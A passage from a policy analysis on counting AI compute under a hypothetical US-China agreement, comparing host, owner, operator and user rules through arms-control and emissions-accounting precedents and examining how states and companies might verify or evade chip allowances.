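In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which would abolish their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. West Germany owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles with ranges within those limits, but the United States controlled their nuclear warheads. Time reported that Washington wanted to leave the missiles out of a Soviet-American deal because they belonged to West Germany. Moscow answered that it was less concerned about the missiles than about the warheads. In effect, Washington wanted to assign the weapons to the state that owned the missiles, while Moscow wanted to assign them to the state that controlled the warheads.

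West Germany rejected the Soviet demand in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). In August its chancellor, Helmut Kohl, offered to dismantle the missiles if the superpowers agreed to eliminate their own missiles worldwide, settled how to verify this, brought the treaty into force and destroyed the missiles on schedule, according to the White House statement in the Reagan Library (1987). In the same statement, the White House insisted that the German missiles had never been a matter for talks between the superpowers.

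The two sides reached a compromise in September. As the Los Angeles Times (1987) described it, the treaty would not mention the 72 missiles, West Germany would dismantle them, and the warheads would leave the country. Soviet negotiators reopened the issue in October and asked for strict guarantees, but the outcome in December was much the same. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* said the German step "parallels" the treaty.

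So the negotiators got the result they wanted without deciding whose missiles they were, because the owner, which was not a party to the treaty, made a separate promise. A compute agreement between the United States and China could work the same way, with the UAE promising separately to limit what G42 owns.

Assigning missiles to a state was easier because the INF Treaty set the limit at zero, so missiles due for destruction didn't have to fit within anyone's national total. Under a system of allowances, a state would have had to give up equivalent weapons to make room for the 72 Pershings. The Pershing's warhead could also be removed, so the United States could take its warheads home and leave West Germany with missiles that had no nuclear use. If Oracle and OpenAI left Stargate UAE, the chips would stay, and another company could probably run them.

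Britain has rights to 58 Trident missiles, but not to any particular 58. Its submarines collect missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy at Kings Bay, Georgia, and return them for maintenance. A cloud customer is in a similar position when it rents a quantity of computing power without knowing which chips will supply it.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. In the *Agreed Statements*, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the two countries promised not to transfer such weapons to other states, but the promise does not apply to "any patterns of cooperation" that already existed when they signed. An official analysis of START, also hosted by the Federation, records that both sides recognised only one such pattern, between the United States and Britain. The United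 States had to notify the Soviet Union of transfers under it.

Missiles aboard British submarines therefore did not count against the American limit, and Britain had no limit because it was not a party to the treaty. This was strictly a gap, but Moscow could tolerate it because Britain had only four Trident submarines planned or under construction, and the notices showed how many missiles went to them.

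A similar exemption in a compute agreement could be very large. The United States could describe its chip agreement with the UAE, reportedly for 500,000 chips a year, as an existing pattern of cooperation. China would be unlikely to accept that without a limit on the number of chips, although START needed no such limit for British missiles.

### Tanks that changed owner on paper

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) is a closer precedent because it gave states numerical limits above zero. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. It covered tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

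The treaty (FCDO 1993) allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks in this area and any single state no more than 13,300. The members of each alliance divided its total among themselves, and each state was then solely responsible for keeping to its share. American tanks in West Germany counted towards the American share, so within the area the treaty followed something like an owner rule. The treaty also had nested zones, and in the central one, which included Germany and Poland, each alliance could have only 7,500 tanks in active units, whichever member owned them.

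Under the basic counting rule, every weapon of a listed type within the area counted unless it met one of seven exceptions, such as belonging to a historical collection or crossing the area and leaving within seven days. An exception also had to fit the state's normal practice. The official American analysis, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, gives the example of a state that had long kept about 50 tanks for research and then claimed to have 500. That state would have to explain the change and would bear the burden of proof.

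The Soviet Union lowered its count in two ways before the treaty took effect. One was to move weapons out of the area the treaty covered. A history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists' website reports that the Soviet army sent about 8,000 tanks to divisions in Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. American officials told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that such transfers had cut the number of weapons due for destruction from about 100,000 to about 50,000. The transfers also reduced the number of sites open to inspection, which by the Soviet count fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

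The other way was to reassign weapons without moving them out of the area. The Soviet high command put three army divisions under the naval infantry and gave 813 tanks to a new coastal defence force. It then argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. The other 21 signatories replied that the treaty counted every tank in the area, regardless of which organization held it. Several of them stopped work on ratification until the dispute was over.

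The parties settled the dispute in June 1991. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the Soviet Union agreed to remove 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery from the treaty area, to make up for those in its naval infantry and coastal defence forces. In future, weapons of the listed types would count "regardless of subordination" unless a document made an explicit exception. The Soviet Union did not have to admit that its reading of the treaty had been wrong. According to another history at the Federation of American Scientists, it also pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons east of the Urals by the end of 1995.

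Both methods could be used with chips. A company could ship them to a state outside the agreement, or sell them on paper to an affiliate that claimed an exemption. The CFE's remedy for reassignment would carry over fairly well. The agreement would count every chip of a listed type, and a state that wanted an exception would have to prove it. The CFE dealt with relocation less well, through a political bargain reached after the tanks had already gone. A compute agreement could avoid the same problem only by covering nearly every country where a company might build data centres.

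Tanks are much easier to count than chips because the army that owns a tank normally also operates and uses it. The CFE therefore had to reconcile only two of the four rules, owner and host. Chips, by contrast, can be rented by the hour to customers in another country, so their owner and user may be in different states.

### Two ceilings for one tank

The CFE's division into two alliances made little sense after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. In November 1999 the parties, by then 30 states, signed an adaptation that replaced what the White House (1999) called the treaty's "obsolete bloc-to-bloc structure". Each state would have a national ceiling on the weapons it held. Each state with territory in the area would also have a territorial ceiling on the ground weapons on its soil, including those of other states.

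The figures for tanks in the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) show how the two worked together:

| State | National ceiling | Territorial ceiling | Room for foreign tanks if the state fills its own ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 | 1,260 |
| Netherlands | 520 | 809 | 289 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 | 143 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 | 0 |
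| Russia | 6,350 | 6,350 | 0 |
| United States | 1,812 | None | Not applicable |

Suppose the United States had kept 1,000 tanks in Germany. They would have counted towards both the American national ceiling of 1,812 and Germany's territorial ceiling of 4,704. Germany could still have held the 3,444 tanks allowed by its own national ceiling, leaving room for 260 more from other allies. Each American tank would have counted towards only one national ceiling, so the sum of national holdings would still have been correct. Luxembourg had no tanks and a national ceiling of zero, but its territorial ceiling allowed it to host 143.

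The territorial ceilings were meant to prevent a build-up in any one place from which an army could launch a surprise attack, according to the Arms Control Association. National ceilings alone would not have prevented this. Aircraft and helicopters had no territorial ceilings. The American analysis of the original treaty explains that they were left out of its zones because they move so easily that limits by location would be extremely hard to implement and verify. The people using a chip can change in seconds without the chip moving, so a territorial limit on compute would control very little beyond where the machines are.

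Several of the adaptation's details deal with problems that have already come up in the Gulf:

- Foreign weapons could be in a country only with its explicit consent in advance, or under international law or a UN Security Council resolution. The host therefore had a veto over most deployments that would use up its territorial ceiling.
- Every weapon in the area had to be "accounted for and controlled by a State Party". If a state could not exercise its authority over some of them, this did not release it from its obligations. The UAE could not have escaped a clause like that by arguing that it cannot see what American companies compute.
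- A state could raise a ceiling only if another state lowered its own by the same amount. Without everyone's consent, the increase for tanks over five years was at most 40 or 20 per cent of the ceiling, whichever was greater, and never more than 150.
- A host could exceed its territorial ceiling temporarily, normally by up to 153 tanks and in some countries by up to 459 in exceptional circumstances. Going above 153 triggered a conference of all the parties within seven days.

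States did trade entitlements. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia transferred the right to 385 weapons to Kazakhstan, which previously had no such right. That number equals the sum of Kazakhstan's five national ceilings in the 1999 text.

The adaptation never entered into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* shows that all 30 states signed, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia ratified. NATO members did not ratify mainly because Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova, contrary to promises Russia made when it signed. Russia's parliament accused these members of inventing pretexts. It also complained that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could host NATO forces without any ceiling because they were outside the treaty.

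Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and left in November 2023 (Meduza, *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2023). The United States then suspended its own obligations, citing Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine (Sullivan, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, 2023).

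Double ceilings could still work. The parties agreed on all the numbers, and their dispute was over troops that host governments did not want and territory outside the treaty. But nobody has tried the system. The ceilings were also loose. At the start of 1999 the United States held 3,465 weapons in the area, less than half of the 7,582 that its five new ceilings allowed, and European armies were shrinking. Compute is growing fast, so a ceiling on it would constrain governments soon after signing, and they would argue harder over each number.

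### Treaties that combine several tests with "or"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 each list several connections between a state and an activity or object. Any one of these connections is enough to create a duty.

Article III of the NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and record-keeping, on all nuclear material in peaceful activities "within the territory of such State", "under its jurisdiction", or "carried out under its control anywhere". The first test is a host rule, while the third also covers activities abroad and is closer to an operator rule. A state therefore could not escape safeguards by building a reactor in another country and running it from home.

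The NPT's wording can give two states a duty to put the same uranium under safeguards, since one state's territory can contain a plant under another's control. This overlap does little harm because the treaty does not limit how much peaceful nuclear material a state may have.

Inspectors still need to know which government will answer their questions. The model safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that carries out the inspections, therefore assigns responsibility for each shipment of nuclear material. The exporting and importing states agree on when responsibility passes, which must be no later than the material's arrival at its destination. A country does not become responsible just because a shipment crosses its territory or travels on a ship under its flag.

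This is a good model for chips in transit, which a host rule could otherwise count twice or not at all. It helps much less with tenants. Uranium has to be where the reactor is, and a transfer leaves shipping records. But a French developer can take over machines in Oman from an Indian one without anything visible to customs officers crossing a border.

The CWC's rules are broader still. Article I requires each party to destroy chemical weapons "it owns or possesses", and also those "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control". This combines tests of ownership and physical possession with one close to the host rule. Under Article III, a state must also report weapons on its territory that another state owns and possesses at a place under that other state's control, such as a foreign military base.

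The convention has a separate rule for weapons that one state abandoned in another without its consent after 1925. It divides responsibility between the state that owned the weapons and the state where they lie. The first must destroy them and provide the money, experts and equipment, and the second must cooperate. Japan has been paying to destroy shells that its army left in China during the Second World War.

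Both treaties join their tests with "or" so that some state is always responsible, much like the AI drafts that hold several states responsible for the same research. Like those drafts, they suit duties such as declaring a site better than they suit allowances. Under the CWC's tests, a data centre in the UAE with Emirati-owned chips in an American operator's possession could count in full against both the UAE and the United States.

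### Whose fuel does a ship burn?

Climate negotiators came closest to debating the four rules directly. Countries report their greenhouse gas emissions under the UN climate convention, but ships and aircraft on international journeys emit much of theirs outside any country. In 1996 the convention's secretariat set out eight ways to assign the fuel they burn, known as bunker fuel, to countries. UNFCCC (1996) describes a ship that is registered in one country and owned by a company in another, which is itself owned by companies in other countries. A manager elsewhere runs the ship, an agency in yet another country supplies the crew, and charterers and sub-charterers pay for the voyage. A Gulf data centre could have a similar arrangement, apart from the crew.

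The next table pairs each option with the nearest compute rule. The pairing is an interpretation; the objections come from the paper.

| Option: assign the emissions by | Nearest compute rule | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing; report them separately | None | Nobody is clearly responsible for controlling them |
| 2. Each country's share of other emissions | None | Could distort the totals of landlocked countries and small ones with big ports |
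| 3. Where the fuel is sold | Host, roughly | Ships and aircraft can fill up elsewhere |
| 4. The company's nationality, the country of registration or the operator's country | Owner or operator | Companies can move, merge or change their leases |
| 5. Where the ship or aircraft departs or arrives | None | Complex for journeys with many short stops |
| 6. Where the passengers or cargo depart or arrive | User, loosely | No system to collect the data |
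| 7. The passengers' country of origin or the cargo owner's country | User | Costly, and cargo can change owner on the way |
| 8. The national space where the emissions occur | Host | Misses emissions in international waters or above them |

The secretariat marked the last four as less practical because they needed too much data or did not cover the whole world. The user variants did badly because someone would have to trace every customer and match each one to a share of the fuel. A user rule for compute would face the same problem.

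Option 3 had good data but produced odd results. In 1990 the Netherlands reported 40.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from bunker fuel, twice as much as Germany or the United Kingdom, because so many ships fill up in Dutch ports. A host rule for compute would similarly give the UAE a high total. The Dutch also had little control over how ships used the fuel, and taxing it might just send the ships to another port.

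Option 4 combined three tests, and the paper found that they had different strengths. Airlines usually know how much fuel they take on, and an airline's home country is well placed to make it use less. For shipping, the country of registration already receives some records but often has little direct responsibility for how its ships operate. The operator's country seemed too far removed from the ship's finances and maintenance. Only the shipping company's home government appeared to have real influence over emissions, and even that influence looked limited.

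In the paper's figures from the early 1990s, ship registration and ownership differed widely. Panama and Liberia together had 28.5 per cent of the world's cargo fleet by carrying capacity on their registers, but neither was among the 19 main owners. Greek companies owned 14.8 per cent of the fleet, but only 7.2 per cent was registered in Greece. For the United States the figures were 8.7 and 2.3 per cent. If an owner rule for compute went by where a company is registered instead of by its ultimate parent, a small state would have a strong incentive to sell registrations, as Panama did for ships, and let its allowance fill up with machines it had no use for.

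The convention's scientific advisory body kept options 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for further work, according to a report hosted by GRID-Arendal, a Norwegian environmental centre. That dropped the purest versions of the host and user rules. The parties could not agree on any of the remaining options, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 in effect adopted option 1. It required developed countries to work on these emissions through the UN's aviation and shipping agencies, as the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* explains. CE Delft (2021) confirms that the protocol's national targets excluded emissions from international aviation. They also excluded those from international shipping.

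Negotiators meant to return to the question. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency reports that the European Union wanted the options assessed in time for a choice by 2005, but was also willing to consider leaving the fuel unassigned. A submission in UNFCCC (1999) argued that governments should first decide what policies they wanted and then choose an accounting method to suit. This was sensible, but it gave everyone a reason to wait. The UNFCCC chronology of the talks shows that in 2010 and 2011 negotiators only took note of reports from the two agencies and asked for more.

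Regulators have since avoided the question by making companies responsible for emissions. The aviation agency's scheme requires airlines to do the offsetting, and assigns each airline to a state mainly so that a government supervises it. Since 2024 the EU's carbon market has made shipping companies pay for half of their emissions on voyages between EU and non-EU ports. Neither scheme requires anyone to decide which country's national total should include the fuel. A compute agreement could likewise license companies directly, but it would then limit companies rather than states.

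The precedent is less discouraging for compute than it looks, for two reasons. First, nearly every chip on Earth stands in some state's territory, so the fatal objection to option 8 does not apply. Second, governments could leave bunker fuel out without much harm, because aviation and shipping each produced only about 2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide in 1990, and a factory could not escape its national target by going to sea. But if a compute agreement left out data centres whose builder, operator and tenant came from different countries, companies would quickly arrange to have more of them.

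### Shares, control and leases in company accounts

Companies that report their own emissions face the question of which jointly owned or rented assets to include. Most follow the Corporate Standard of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which two organisations, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, publish. It offers three approaches:

1. Equity share: the company counts each operation's emissions in proportion to its economic interest, which is usually its percentage of ownership.
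2. Financial control: it counts all emissions from operations whose financial and operating policies it can direct in order to benefit economically, and none from the others. Partners with joint financial control count their equity shares.
3. Operational control: it counts all emissions from operations where it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies, and none from the others.

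Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100-equivalents. An Emirati company owns 60 per cent of it and has financial control, while an American company owns 40 per cent and runs the site. If states counted compute the way companies count emissions, equity share would give the UAE 60,000 and the United States 40,000. Financial control would give all 100,000 to the UAE, and operational control would give them all to the United States.

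If the partners choose different methods, the same compute can be counted twice or not at all. If the Emirati company used financial control and the American one operational control, both would count the full 100,000, and if they swapped methods, neither would count any. The Corporate Standard accepts some double counting in voluntary reports as long as companies disclose their method, but says that emissions trading schemes need to avoid it. An allowance is much more like a trading scheme than a voluntary report, so a treaty would have to impose one method on everybody.

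Equity share would at least solve the American affiliates rule's problem with chains of ownership. If an investor held 36 per cent of a data centre's value, equity share would assign 36 per cent of the chips to the investor's home state, whereas the American rule could assign it all of them. Equity share would also handle a sale of G42 to several American buyers, none with a majority, because nobody would need to identify an ultimate parent. But it would assign chips to a state even where ownership brings no control over them. If a Norwegian pension fund owned 10 per cent of a Saudi data centre, its stake would use up some of Norway's allowance, even though the Norwegian government could not switch off any of the chips.

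Leases have their own guidance, which separates two kinds. A finance lease passes most of the risks and rewards of ownership to the tenant, typically for most of the asset's life. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting. The guidance usually places the emissions from running the asset as follows:

| Approach | Finance lease | Operating lease |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share or financial control | Tenant | Owner |
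| Operational control | Tenant | Tenant |

The other side reports the emissions too, but in a separate category for indirect emissions, called scope 3. This keeps the overlap visible. A compute register could do the same by listing a tenant's machines without adding them to the total for the tenant's state.

The guidance would treat a long, exclusive lease of Stargate UAE very differently from cloud computing sold by the hour. If OpenAI had a finance lease on the chips, it would count them under all three approaches, even if G42 held legal title. With an operating lease, whether OpenAI counted them would depend on the approach. Companies already try to get the lease classification that makes their balance sheets look best, and they would have another reason to influence the classification if it also decided which country's allowance they used.

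### Counting emissions where people consume the goods

National climate targets use territorial accounts, which cover emissions within a country's borders and in offshore areas under its jurisdiction. Under this host rule, if a factory in China makes steel for a bridge in France, China counts the emissions, whoever owns the factory.

Researchers also calculate consumption-based accounts, which move the emissions to the country where people finally use the goods:

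consumption emissions = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports.

Counting emissions where goods and services are consumed, rather than where they are produced, changes national totals substantially. In *Consumption-based accounting of CO2 emissions* (2010), Steven Davis and Ken Caldeira estimated that 23 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2004, or 6.2 billion tonnes, came from making goods and services for people in other countries. Consumption accounts would have lowered China's total by 22.5 per cent, the share of its emissions attributable to net exports. They would have raised the American total by about 12 per cent, because net imports made up 10.8 per cent of the emissions from American consumption. In some countries, including Switzerland, Sweden and the United Kingdom, imports made up more than 30 per cent of the emissions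 from consumption.

The UAE could adapt China's argument about carbon to compute, saying that it hosts the machines largely for foreigners and should not have to use its own allowance for them. Reassigning compute would probably change national totals far more than reassigning carbon, because a whole data-centre campus could move to another country's account.

Consumption accounts, however, go further than the user rule. They follow a product to its final buyer, so the steel's emissions count towards France rather than the construction company's home state. Applied to compute, this method would assign OpenAI's machines to the countries of the people who send questions to its models. Those people do not control what else the chips are used for, and their governments could not stop a dangerous training run.

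Consumption-based accounts also depend on estimates. Researchers combine trade statistics with tables of what each industry buys from the others, and publish the results years later. These estimates are good enough to show that rich countries import a lot of carbon, but an inspector could not check them by visiting a building. Governments still use territorial accounts for their targets, even though the largest exporters of carbon would gain from a change. A power station's location is easy to establish, and the government there can regulate it.

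## Counting by location or by ownership: what inspectors track and what can be gamed

Unlike a power station, the chips in a data centre can be moved by lorry, so under a host rule a verifier would have to locate the chips as well as the data centres. Under an owner rule, it would have to know who held title to each chip, which nobody can tell by looking at the hardware.

### Finding the sites

Under a host rule, inspectors would start with declared facilities. *Saudi Arabia's data center race* (Diaaeddine, 2026) reports that the country had more than 60 operating data centres by September 2026, and that their combined capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to about 440 MW in 2025. That averages about 7 MW each. Most of them presumably hold ordinary servers, but inspectors would need to check, because 7 MW of AI chips at Humain's ratio of compute to power would come to about 5,600 H100-equivalents.

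A host might also leave sites off its list. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe five ways to look for undeclared data centres without the host's permission, and a way to defeat each:

| Evidence | What would reveal a site | How a host could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling units and waste heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
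| Electricity data | Consumption typical of a large cluster | Put the data centre in a power plant |
| Customs records | Chip imports far above what declared sites need | Use older chips or make chips locally |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Insiders | Reports from staff, contractors or residents | Keep the workforce small and secretive |

Customs records would probably be the most useful of these in the Gulf, which has no advanced chip factories and must import all its advanced chips. Satellite images could be hard to interpret there. The UAE has reportedly considered building data centres underground to protect them from attack, so an underground site would not by itself be a sign of cheating.

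### Counting the chips and following them

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so no single site needs to be large. But the chips come from a few factories that inspectors can watch.

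Inspectors begin by counting the chips at declared facilities, then install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving every AI chip a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the host's declared inventory. They point to the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year, partly to count the warheads on deployed missiles.

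After the first count, the host's total should follow from a simple sum:

chips now = chips at the last count + arrivals − departures − chips destroyed.

Suppose the UAE starts with 100,000 H100-equivalents, imports 60,000, exports 10,000 and destroys 5,000 in front of inspectors. It should then have 145,000. If inspectors find only 138,000, the other 7,000 could be in a hidden site, in another country or in a scrapyard. Under the agreement, they could keep counting against the UAE's allowance until the UAE proved where they had gone. A host would then gain nothing by losing track of chips, though chips lost through honest mistakes would count against it too.

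Chips could also show where they are by answering signals from several servers around the world. The time each answer took would limit how far the chip could be from that server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300,000 km a second, so a chip whose answer arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server sending its signal must be within 150 km. A host could delay the answer to make a chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer without extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and giving it to another device. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem. The method would also need new chips or an extra processor beside each old one, and it is too imprecise for some borders, such as the one between the Emirati city of Al Ain and the adjoining Omani town of Al Buraimi.

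### Moving compute out of a host's total

The simplest way to shift compute under a host rule is to build in another country. If the United States had used up its allowance and Bahrain had 200,000 H100-equivalents to spare, an American developer could rent a campus in Bahrain. This would be legal, and the world's total would stay within the agreed limit. It would be a problem only if the agreement were also meant to keep a balance between states, because American companies could expand well beyond their country's share. Bahrain could charge for the use of its spare allowance, much as some states charge foreign ships to fly their flag. An agreement could cancel allowances left unused for several years, but a state could avoid this by finding a tenant.

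Building in a state outside the agreement would be worse, since the chips would not count against any allowance. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues includes a presumption against sending chips to such states. An agreement with allowances could add that a chip stays on the exporting state's account until another party confirms its arrival. If the UAE let 50,000 H100-equivalents go to a non-party, those chips would still count against the UAE's allowance. If Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, were bound by the agreement, it would have the same reason to refuse such sales. The rule would not affect chips already in non-party states when the agreement began.

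If the count took place once a year, an owner could also send chips still in their crates across the border the week before and bring them back the week after. Installed machines are much harder to move. A continuous record of arrivals and departures would reveal such shipments, and averaging the count over the year would remove nearly all the benefit.

Small sites are a bigger problem if the agreement ignores data centres below a certain size. With a threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents, a company could split 100,000 across 21 buildings of about 4,760 each, and none would count. Each building would need only 4 to 6 MW, less than the average Saudi data centre, so it would be hard to spot from satellite images or electricity records. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even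 relatively small ones.

The remedy is to count every chip of a listed type, whatever the site's size, and to use thresholds only to decide how often inspectors visit. That would close the gap in the accounts, though inspectors would still have to visit 21 buildings instead of one.

### Servers under a foreign flag

A host could also argue that a data centre on its soil legally belongs to another state. The idea comes from data embassies, which are data centres, or rooms in them, that one state uses in another under special legal protection. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg so that its government could keep working if an attack or disaster destroyed its servers at home. Monaco followed in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

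Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, described the arrangement as "our territory, our jurisdiction" (Euronews, 2019). Luxembourg's government disagreed in the explanatory memorandum printed with the agreement in a parliamentary bill (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi No 7185*, 2017), which states that the centre is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. Laura Kask, quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, said Estonia negotiated a separate agreement because it did not want to be the first to test in court whether the convention covered servers.

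Under a host rule based on territory, chips in Estonia's data embassy would count against Luxembourg. The text of Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg supports this. Estonia owns the equipment but leases the space, and Luxembourg law fills any gaps left by international and European law. Even a real embassy stands on the host's territory, and the host has only promised to stay out of it.

Checking them would be harder, because no Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, except in an emergency such as a fire, and the premises are exempt from search. Luxembourg might therefore owe inspectors access to premises it had promised not to enter. One clause bars Estonia from using the premises in a way that conflicts with international law. If both states had joined a compute agreement, Luxembourg could argue that refusing inspectors was such a use. It would be safer for the compute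 agreement to forbid parties from granting any immunity that blocks a count.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Estonia's servers store government records, so little compute is at stake. Saudi Arabia has proposed something similar for commercial data centres. In April 2025 its telecoms regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub. Two are for large AI and cloud companies that want to serve customers worldwide from the kingdom, according to the regulator's announcement (CST, 2025). A hub could be a whole data centre or an isolated part of one (CMS, *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, 2025).

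The first three columns below summarise the law firm CMS's description of the draft. The last column is an inference about an agreement that counted compute by "jurisdiction" instead of territory.

| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | State it might count against under a jurisdiction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's | The foreign state |
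| Extended | An outside operator, under an agreement between the two states | The foreign state's | The foreign state, probably |
| Virtual | A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | That of the customers' home state | Saudi Arabia, probably |

The virtual hub is the easiest to classify. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, foreign law would govern only the "customer content", the software, data and other material customers put on the machines. A French court could order the provider to hand over a French customer's files, but the provider and its chips would remain Saudi.

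The other two hubs are less clear. Suppose Humain's site for xAI, with roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents, became an extended hub under American law. Under a jurisdiction test, Saudi Arabia could claim that all of that compute belonged in the American total, although nobody had moved, sold or reprogrammed a chip. If the hub were instead under the law of a state outside the agreement, the compute might not count against any state's allowance.

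Saudi Arabia would keep considerable power over all three types of hub. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) notes that local authorities could enter a private hub in an emergency, and that the same provisions would normally cover extended hubs. The Saudi Council of Ministers could end an agreement or approval to protect national security or after a break in diplomatic relations. Virtual hubs would then have a transitional period, for example 120 days. In private and extended hubs, the foreign state's privileges would last as long as the two states had agreed in advance.

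These powers are a good reason to count every hub toward the host's allowance. An agreement could do this in one sentence, by counting all chips on a state's territory regardless of which country's law applies to them. Saudi Arabia might object that machines it could not inspect at will were using up its allowance, but it would have chosen to give up that access, and it could make inspection a condition of any hub.

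The question is hypothetical for now, because Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the law. Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation* (2025) lists no step after the consultation ended on 14 May 2025. CMS's undated *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes the law as a draft that is not in force, and the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) also calls it a draft. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) omits it from a list of new Saudi rules, but this is weak evidence because the list covers only a few months. No report of its enactment had appeared by early December 2026.

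The World Economic Forum reports that a Bahraini law already lets foreign states apply their own laws to designated cloud services, with case-by-case approval. The Forum also warns that weak laws on such hosting can create loopholes.

Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders had expected the embassy status in the Saudi draft to help Saudi Arabia get chips that American export controls would otherwise have kept out. Companies would probably try the same argument to get round an allowance.

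### Tracing a chip to its owner

An owner rule would make the status of a hub irrelevant. It would replace the search for buildings with a search through documents. Starting from a serial number in Abu Dhabi, a verifier would have to take four steps:

1. Find the first buyer in the chip maker's sales records. This will often be a company that builds servers.
2. Follow invoices, bills of sale and leases to whoever holds title now. A bank that has lent money against the chip does not own it, but may take it over if the borrower defaults.
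3. Use share registers and accounts to trace that company to its ultimate parent.
4. Establish where the parent has its headquarters.

Five large American companies own most of the world's compute, so under an ownership rule a verifier could classify most chips fairly easily by examining those five. But if inspectors misjudged one parent company, they would misassign every chip its group owned, whereas if they misjudged one hall under a host rule, they would misassign only the chips in that hall.

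The verifier would have to do more work on Gulf companies, starting with state-owned ones. Humain is ultimately owned by a sovereign wealth fund and a state oil company, so the verifier would have to treat the Saudi state as its parent.

Joint projects are harder to assign by ownership. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that AWS and Humain will together make up to 50 MW available in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and that AWS's own cloud region there was due to open in December 2026. Amazon probably owns the chips in its own region, so they would count against the United States. The 50 MW, or at least 40,000 H100-equivalents, could count against either the United States or Saudi Arabia, depending on which partner bought the chips.

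Under a rule that assigns chips to the majority owner's state, a minority stake would normally not change whose allowance they count against. If a Gulf fund bought 10 per cent of an American cloud company, all the company's chips would still count as American, including those in the Gulf, even if the fund had negotiated a seat on the board or guaranteed access to computing power.

### Changing the owner on paper

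Published work on verifying AI agreements is mostly about finding and counting hardware, though Wasil and colleagues mention shell companies as a way to evade financial monitoring. The other methods below are ordinary company finance techniques, applied here to a hypothetical allowance.

**Sale and leaseback.** Suppose an Emirati company owns 100,000 H100-equivalents worth $2 billion and the UAE has reached its limit. The company sells the chips to a leasing firm in Kenya, which has allowance to spare, and rents them back the same day. It also lends the firm the full purchase price. Each month the rent and the loan repayment cancel out, apart from the firm's fee. If the fee were 0.5 per cent of the price a year, taking the chips out of the UAE's total would cost $10 million a year, or $100 per H100-equivalent. Taxes and legal fees would add to this, but it would still be far cheaper than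 building a campus in Kenya.

An agreement could treat the tenant as the owner when a lease covers most of a chip's useful life, as company emissions accounts do for some leases. Companies would then write leases just under the limit. If the limit were 75 per cent of a five-year life, or 45 months, a 44-month lease with an option to renew would avoid it. The agreement would have to assume that tenants use every renewal option, and treat a seller with the right to buy the chips back cheaply as still owning them.

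Lenders often want chips held in a separate special-purpose company, so that they can seize the chips without taking on the borrower's other debts. Even an honest company of this kind can be hard to assign to a state under an ownership rule, because its shares may belong to a trust set up for the purpose, leaving it with no parent in the usual sense. If the agreement fell back on the place of registration, owners would register these companies wherever allowance was easiest to get. A better default would be to keep counting the chips against the state of the last owner whose nationality inspectors had confirmed, until someone showed who now bore the risk of loss and received the profit.

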